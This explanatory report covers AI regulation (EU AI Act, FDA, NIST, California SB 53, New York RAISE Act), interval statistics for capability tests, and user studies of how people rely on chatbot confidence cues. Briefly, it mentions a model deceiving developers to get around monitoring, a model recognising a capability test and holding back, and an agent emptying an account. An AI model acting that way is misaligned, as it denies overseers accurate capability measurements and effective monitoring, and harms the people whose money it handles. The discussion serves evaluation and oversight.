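Technical standards should settle such details, but they are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The delay was one reason for an amendment that postponed the Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment delayed the rules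 without fixing the Act's underlying problems.

The US Food and Drug Administration's rule for software that diagnoses eye disease from photographs of the retina is much more specific. Developers must give a confidence interval for every measure of performance. If they test several images from the same patient, they may not treat the images as independent without a good reason. Miller makes the same point about related questions. Developers must also measure how much the results vary with the camera and its operator, as D'Amour and colleagues' results with networks for diabetic eye disease suggest they should.

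The rule requires four measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the software detects, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. The positive and negative predictive values are the shares of positive and negative results that are right, and these depend on how common the disease is. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, a positive result is right 69% of the time in a clinic where 20% of patients are ill, but only 16% where 2% are. The rule also requires a protocol for deciding which changes to the device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A developer therefore has to consider whether the old figures still hold after an update.

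Both regimes rely on the claim about measurement, because the stated accuracy is useful to a buyer only if it carries over from the test to the clinic or office. The FDA makes this more plausible by fixing the disease, the type of image and the conditions of use in advance. The AI Act covers everything from hiring software to border control, so it requires developers to describe when the figure might not hold. Neither regime depends on the claim about construction or requires developers to show that a system's stated confidence is calibrated. A buyer who plans to send low-confidence cases to a human needs to know this as much as the error rate.

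NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, recommends that organisations test a system in conditions similar to its intended use, document the limits on applying the results elsewhere, and record any risks they cannot measure. An organisation can follow this advice even if it believes some of its risks cannot be measured. The framework does not prescribe a method for calculating error rates.

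AI 800-2, a NIST draft from January 2026, gives more detail on automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three groups of practices, for choosing objectives and benchmarks, running tests, and analyzing and reporting results. The guidance is also voluntary, and it states that such tests can't meet every evaluation objective. NIST's *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (2026) calls tests before release valuable but points to a growing need to monitor systems in real-world settings.

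### Laws about rare, severe harm

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, such as help with building a biological weapon, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what they will do about them. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, but the law does not require them to report an accuracy figure.

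New York's RAISE Act will take a similar approach from 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), whereas California allows 15 days.

These laws rest on the premise that the claim about measurement does not hold for the harms they cover. As in aviation, no practical amount of testing can show that catastrophes are rare enough, so the laws require a plan in advance and a prompt report of even a single incident. In California, for example, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This definition concerns what the model did and how, so developers must report the incident even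 if the model's average error rate is low.

Developers also need statistics to apply their plans, because many frameworks depend on capability tests. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that can complete at least half of all cyberattack tasks of a certain kind. It tests a model on 40 such tasks, and the model completes 16. The score is 40%, but the 95% interval runs from about 25% to 55%, so the test hasn't shown that the model is below the threshold. A cautious developer would compare the upper end of the interval with the threshold. It would also have to consider whether the model recognised the test and held back, because the interval doesn't account for that possibility.

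A plan can look excellent on paper and still fail, and outsiders have few ways to tell in advance. They can check an accuracy figure more easily, but they can learn little from it about the risk of a catastrophe. A hospital that uses a frontier model to summarise patient records would learn about the model's ordinary mistakes from the kind of testing the AI Act requires, but almost nothing about them from a framework for catastrophic risk.

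### What each view of networks recommends

On the view that a network is a fitted statistical model, developers should first say where their test cases came from. They should report the error rate with an interval that allows for related cases, and break the errors down by group. They should also test calibration on labelled cases and state how the scoring treats "I don't know", since that affects how often a model guesses. If they plan to claim an improvement over a rival, they should decide how large the test will be before running it.

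Researchers who study mechanisms would put more effort into choosing test cases. They would want developers to report separate error rates for conditions where a known mechanism tends to fail, such as questions about famous names or long taxi routes.

People who explain systems by their apparent goals would worry most about a test that the system recognises as a test. They would ask developers to vary the stated purpose of the test, compare the results with records of real use, and read the worst attempts as well as averaging the results. Safety engineers would also ask developers to report how severe each failure was and whether an independent check would have caught it. For agents, they would also want repeated attempts at each task.

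Following these recommendations costs money, and developers sometimes have to choose between them. A thousand routine questions give a narrow interval, while the same budget might pay for only 20 long, realistic exercises, with an interval of 20 points either way. The better choice depends on what the results will be used to decide. The thousand questions are more useful for choosing between two models for sorting post. However, one exercise in which an agent emptied an account would matter more than any interval when deciding whether to give it access to a company's payment system.

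All four groups have reason to want the results of individual cases. Chandrahas could not run a paired comparison because developers had published only totals. The Princeton researchers who commented on NIST's draft also want developers to publish records of each attempt. Publishing the questions would let later models train on them, but developers can keep the questions private and still release the outcome of each attempt. METR keeps some of its tasks private and publishes the data from its runs, which let Nguyen and Fithian find the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes.

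## How should users decide when to rely on a system?

A patient's outcome depends on what people do with a system's answers as well as on how many are right. Even if a hospital knows the system's error rate exactly, a doctor can still act on a wrong answer or reject a right one. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice about how to act. A doctor may distrust a chatbot and still use its answer because the ward is busy.

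People rely on a system appropriately when they act on its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. A warning that makes people more sceptical of everything will reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

### When an answer is worth checking

Users don't know in advance which answers are wrong, so in practice they have to decide which ones to check. If a check always reveals the right answer, it is worth doing when:

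cost of checking < chance the answer is wrong × extra cost of acting on a wrong answer

Suppose a hospital spends $5 of a pharmacist's time to check a chatbot's answer. If a mistake about when to take a vitamin costs $20 on average, checking is worthwhile only if the chance of error is above 25%. If a mistake about the dose of a blood thinner costs $10,000 on average, checking is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 0.05%. An answer with a well-calibrated confidence of 95% can therefore be used unchecked for the vitamin but not for the blood thinner. The pharmacist should probably check every answer about blood thinners, because showing that the error rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 error-free test answers.

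Checks are less useful when they miss errors. If the pharmacist's reference book reveals only half of the chatbot's mistakes about vitamins, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 50%.

A confidence score can save money if it helps users tell which answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are wrong, each error costs $60 and each check costs $10. If users know nothing about individual answers, the expected loss on each is $6, which is less than the cost of a check, so it is cheapest to check none and lose $6,000. If they use a confidence score to pick out 200 answers that include 76 of the errors, checking those costs $2,000 and the remaining 24 errors cost $1,440. The total falls to $3,440, although the chatbot's error rate is still 10%.

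### What readers infer from an explanation

Most people who use a chatbot see only its text, so they have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). They showed 301 people in the United States questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right, and the researchers compared these estimates with the models' token probabilities.

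People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally thought the answers were more accurate than they were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' probabilities. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information that readers could not get from the text.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at judging which were right. People were also less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure".

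When the researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But people did not answer more questions correctly, because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people were right 33% of the time when they overruled the model, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. A warning is much more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask a colleague.

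### Answers that express no doubt

Language models have often failed to give such warnings. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models from 2023 on multiple-choice questions and found that they rarely expressed certainty or doubt unless prompted. When asked for a level of certainty or for step-by-step reasoning, the models expressed certainty in 20% of answers and doubt in 14%. Of the answers expressing certainty, 47% were wrong.

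The researchers then showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and only the first words of an assistant's answer to each. People chose to rely on about 90% of the answers that began with an expression of certainty, and to look up about 90% of those that began with doubt. They also relied on nearly 90% of answers with plain openings such as "The answer is", so expressing no doubt had much the same effect as expressing certainty.

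In a longer game, players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking it up. When the assistant's wording matched its accuracy, players made the right choice 97% of the time. For a second group, five of the first 20 answers were confident but wrong. These players made the right choice 76% of the time in those 20 rounds and only 86% in the next 30, when the wording matched the accuracy again. A third group, whose assistant had at first expressed doubt about right answers, recovered to 98%. Each group had only 25 people, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, so the exact figures are uncertain. But they suggest that confident errors have a more lasting effect than unnecessary doubt.

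Post-training may explain why models express so little doubt. Zhou and colleagues found that a reward model trained on people's preferences gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. Training a language model to earn higher scores from this reward model would therefore discourage expressions of doubt.

### Does "I'm not sure" help?

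*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested expressions of doubt on 404 people in the United States, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and were free to look things up. Three groups saw answers from a fictional search engine, which was right on four of the questions, and a fourth group had no system. For two of the first three groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, in either the first person or an impersonal form.

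| What participants saw | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but..." on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| "It's not clear, but..." on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No system | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person phrases significantly reduced agreement and improved accuracy. The impersonal ones had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People with no system did best, which is less surprising given that the system was wrong half the time. On the questions it got wrong, people who saw its answers with no expression of doubt were right 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people who had no system.

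The researchers attached the expressions of doubt at random, so the phrases did not show which answers were wrong. They helped by making people more cautious about an unreliable system, but the same caution could do harm with a more accurate one. An impersonal expression of doubt raised people's accuracy from 33% to 48% when the system was wrong, but lowered it from 95% to 83% when the system was right. If those effects stayed the same for a system that was right 95% of the time, adding impersonal doubt at random would lower people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points. First-person phrases would lower it by about 2 points.

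### When showing uncertainty fails

Later experiments were less encouraging. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people similar medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or each word highlighted according to its token probability. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, and the differences were not significant.

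Two of the displays also changed people's behaviour in unwelcome ways. Highlighting individual words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Scoring each step reduced checking. People opened the model's links on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step scores let people assess an answer without consulting other sources. If so, the scores were no substitute for checking, because accuracy did not improve.

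The content of the displays may be part of the problem. A false drug name can escape highlighting if it is common in similar text. The other two displays used the model's own estimates of its uncertainty, which are often too low for wrong answers. Because each display used a different method to estimate uncertainty, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the level of detail.

People also disagree about what a confidence score means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. One participant thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

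The same researchers showed 5,151 adults a mock chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Confidence labels, percentages and sources had small effects on how people rated the chatbot, which disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whatever label they saw. The study measured people's opinions of a single screen rather than their decisions, so the labels could have different effects in regular use.

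Explaining the uncertainty may not help either. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's average confidence in their decisions was 5.78 out of 7 whether they saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty or no explanation, and their self-reported reliance did not differ significantly.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) recommends using a model's confidence to decide what to check, not as evidence that an answer is true. It also warns that asking for confidence in a slightly different way can change the score enough to alter a decision. A clinic that checks every answer with a confidence score below 95% might check an answer under one wording and accept the same answer under another.

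### Does it matter whether we call a system statistical?

How others describe a system may also affect how much people rely on it. Calling a chatbot "only statistics" may lead people to underrate what it can do, while saying that it knows or believes things may lead them to overrate its reliability.

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested the effect of human-like descriptions on 954 people. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two personal assistants or two legal advisers, and described each product in two ways, one with human-like language, such as what the product knows or decides, and one without. For each pair, participants saw one description of each kind. When asked which product they would trust for their own use, they chose the one with the human-like description 51% of the time, which is consistent with no overall preference.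 The effect varied with the product, and people tended to prefer human-like descriptions of personal assistants.

This is only indirect evidence about reliance, because nobody used the products or saw them make a mistake. To test reliance directly, researchers could give two groups the same chatbot, describe it to one group as a statistical model and to the other as an assistant that knows things, and count how many wrong answers each group accepted.

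Kim and colleagues' results complicate the second worry. "I'm not sure" is more human-like than "It's not clear", but only "I'm not sure" significantly reduced participants' agreement with the system. Participants also did not rate the system that used this phrase as more human-like. Removing human-like language from a chatbot could therefore remove a useful warning.

In 1994, the researchers Bienenstock and Geman correctly described neural networks as statistical models but underestimated what they could learn to recognise. A doctor who thinks a chatbot merely predicts words might make a similar mistake and never ask it to suggest a diagnosis that others have missed. The description is accurate, but the doctor can't use it to work out how often the suggestions would be right.

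Saying that a system "knows" something can mislead because people expect one ability to come with others. A pharmacist who knows the correct dose of a drug probably also knows its common interactions. If we say that a chatbot "knows" the dose, we may assume that it knows the interactions too, although its errors need not follow the human pattern. Inie and colleagues describe a similar risk, that people who see a system process data well will assume it can also make complex decisions.

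It would be more useful to tell a pharmacist how often the chatbot is wrong about doses and how often about interactions. Inie and colleagues doubt that performance figures mean much to the average user, but practice could make them easier to understand. In Zhou and colleagues' game, players with a well-calibrated assistant made almost no mistakes after about 20 rounds of feedback. A hospital could give new users similar practice on questions with known answers, including some that the system gets wrong.

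### Should a clinical system say "I don't know"?

*Can AI Say "I Don't Know"?*, DeBonis's article about the pharmacist and AI researcher Andrea Sikora, reports that language models do not admit uncertainty by default but that developers can improve this. *Computer Says*, an editorial by Starke, Drogt and Jongsma in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, argues that clinical systems should display "epistemic humility", or openness about the limits of what one knows. By this they mean that developers should design systems to show how uncertain a prediction is, what data are missing, and when a decision also depends on the patient's own experience; they do not think software can have virtues.

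The last two are especially useful because they suggest a next step. If a system reports that it has no recent kidney test for a patient, the doctor can order one. If a choice between treatments depends on which side effects the patient would find tolerable, the doctor can ask. A bare "I don't know" gives less guidance, and a junior doctor working alone at night may be no more able to find the answer than the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments.

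Starke and colleagues accept that too much caution can be as misleading as too little. The chatbot in the earlier example gave 100 wrong answers in 1,000. Suppose the pharmacist has time to check only 200. If the chatbot flags 200 answers as uncertain, including 76 of the wrong ones, the pharmacist finds all 76. If a more cautious chatbot flags 800, including 98 of the wrong ones, and the pharmacist checks 200 of those at random, the pharmacist finds only about 25.

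### Trusting the people around the system

Patients can rarely test a clinical system for themselves. Some philosophers argue that trusting software is a mistake, because trust belongs between people, who can take responsibility for what they do. On this view, patients should ask whether to trust the hospital that chose the system, the company that built it and the regulator that approved it. Others think we can trust a system in a more limited sense, by letting it decide certain questions once we have assessed how well it decides them. On either view, someone has to assess the system, and an institution can usually do this better than a patient or an individual doctor.

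A hospital can pool thousands of checked answers, while a single doctor may have checked only 20. The hospital can also set rules in advance, such as always checking doses of blood thinners, so that staff don't have to decide whether each answer is worth the effort of checking. To find out whether the rules work, it would need to record how often staff accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

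Institutions can also have the wrong incentives. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw first-person expressions of doubt gave more correct answers but were less willing to use the system (2.91 out of 5 instead of 3.25). A company that chose designs by how much people wanted to use them would therefore remove the expressions of doubt, even though a hospital trying to reduce wrong decisions would keep them.
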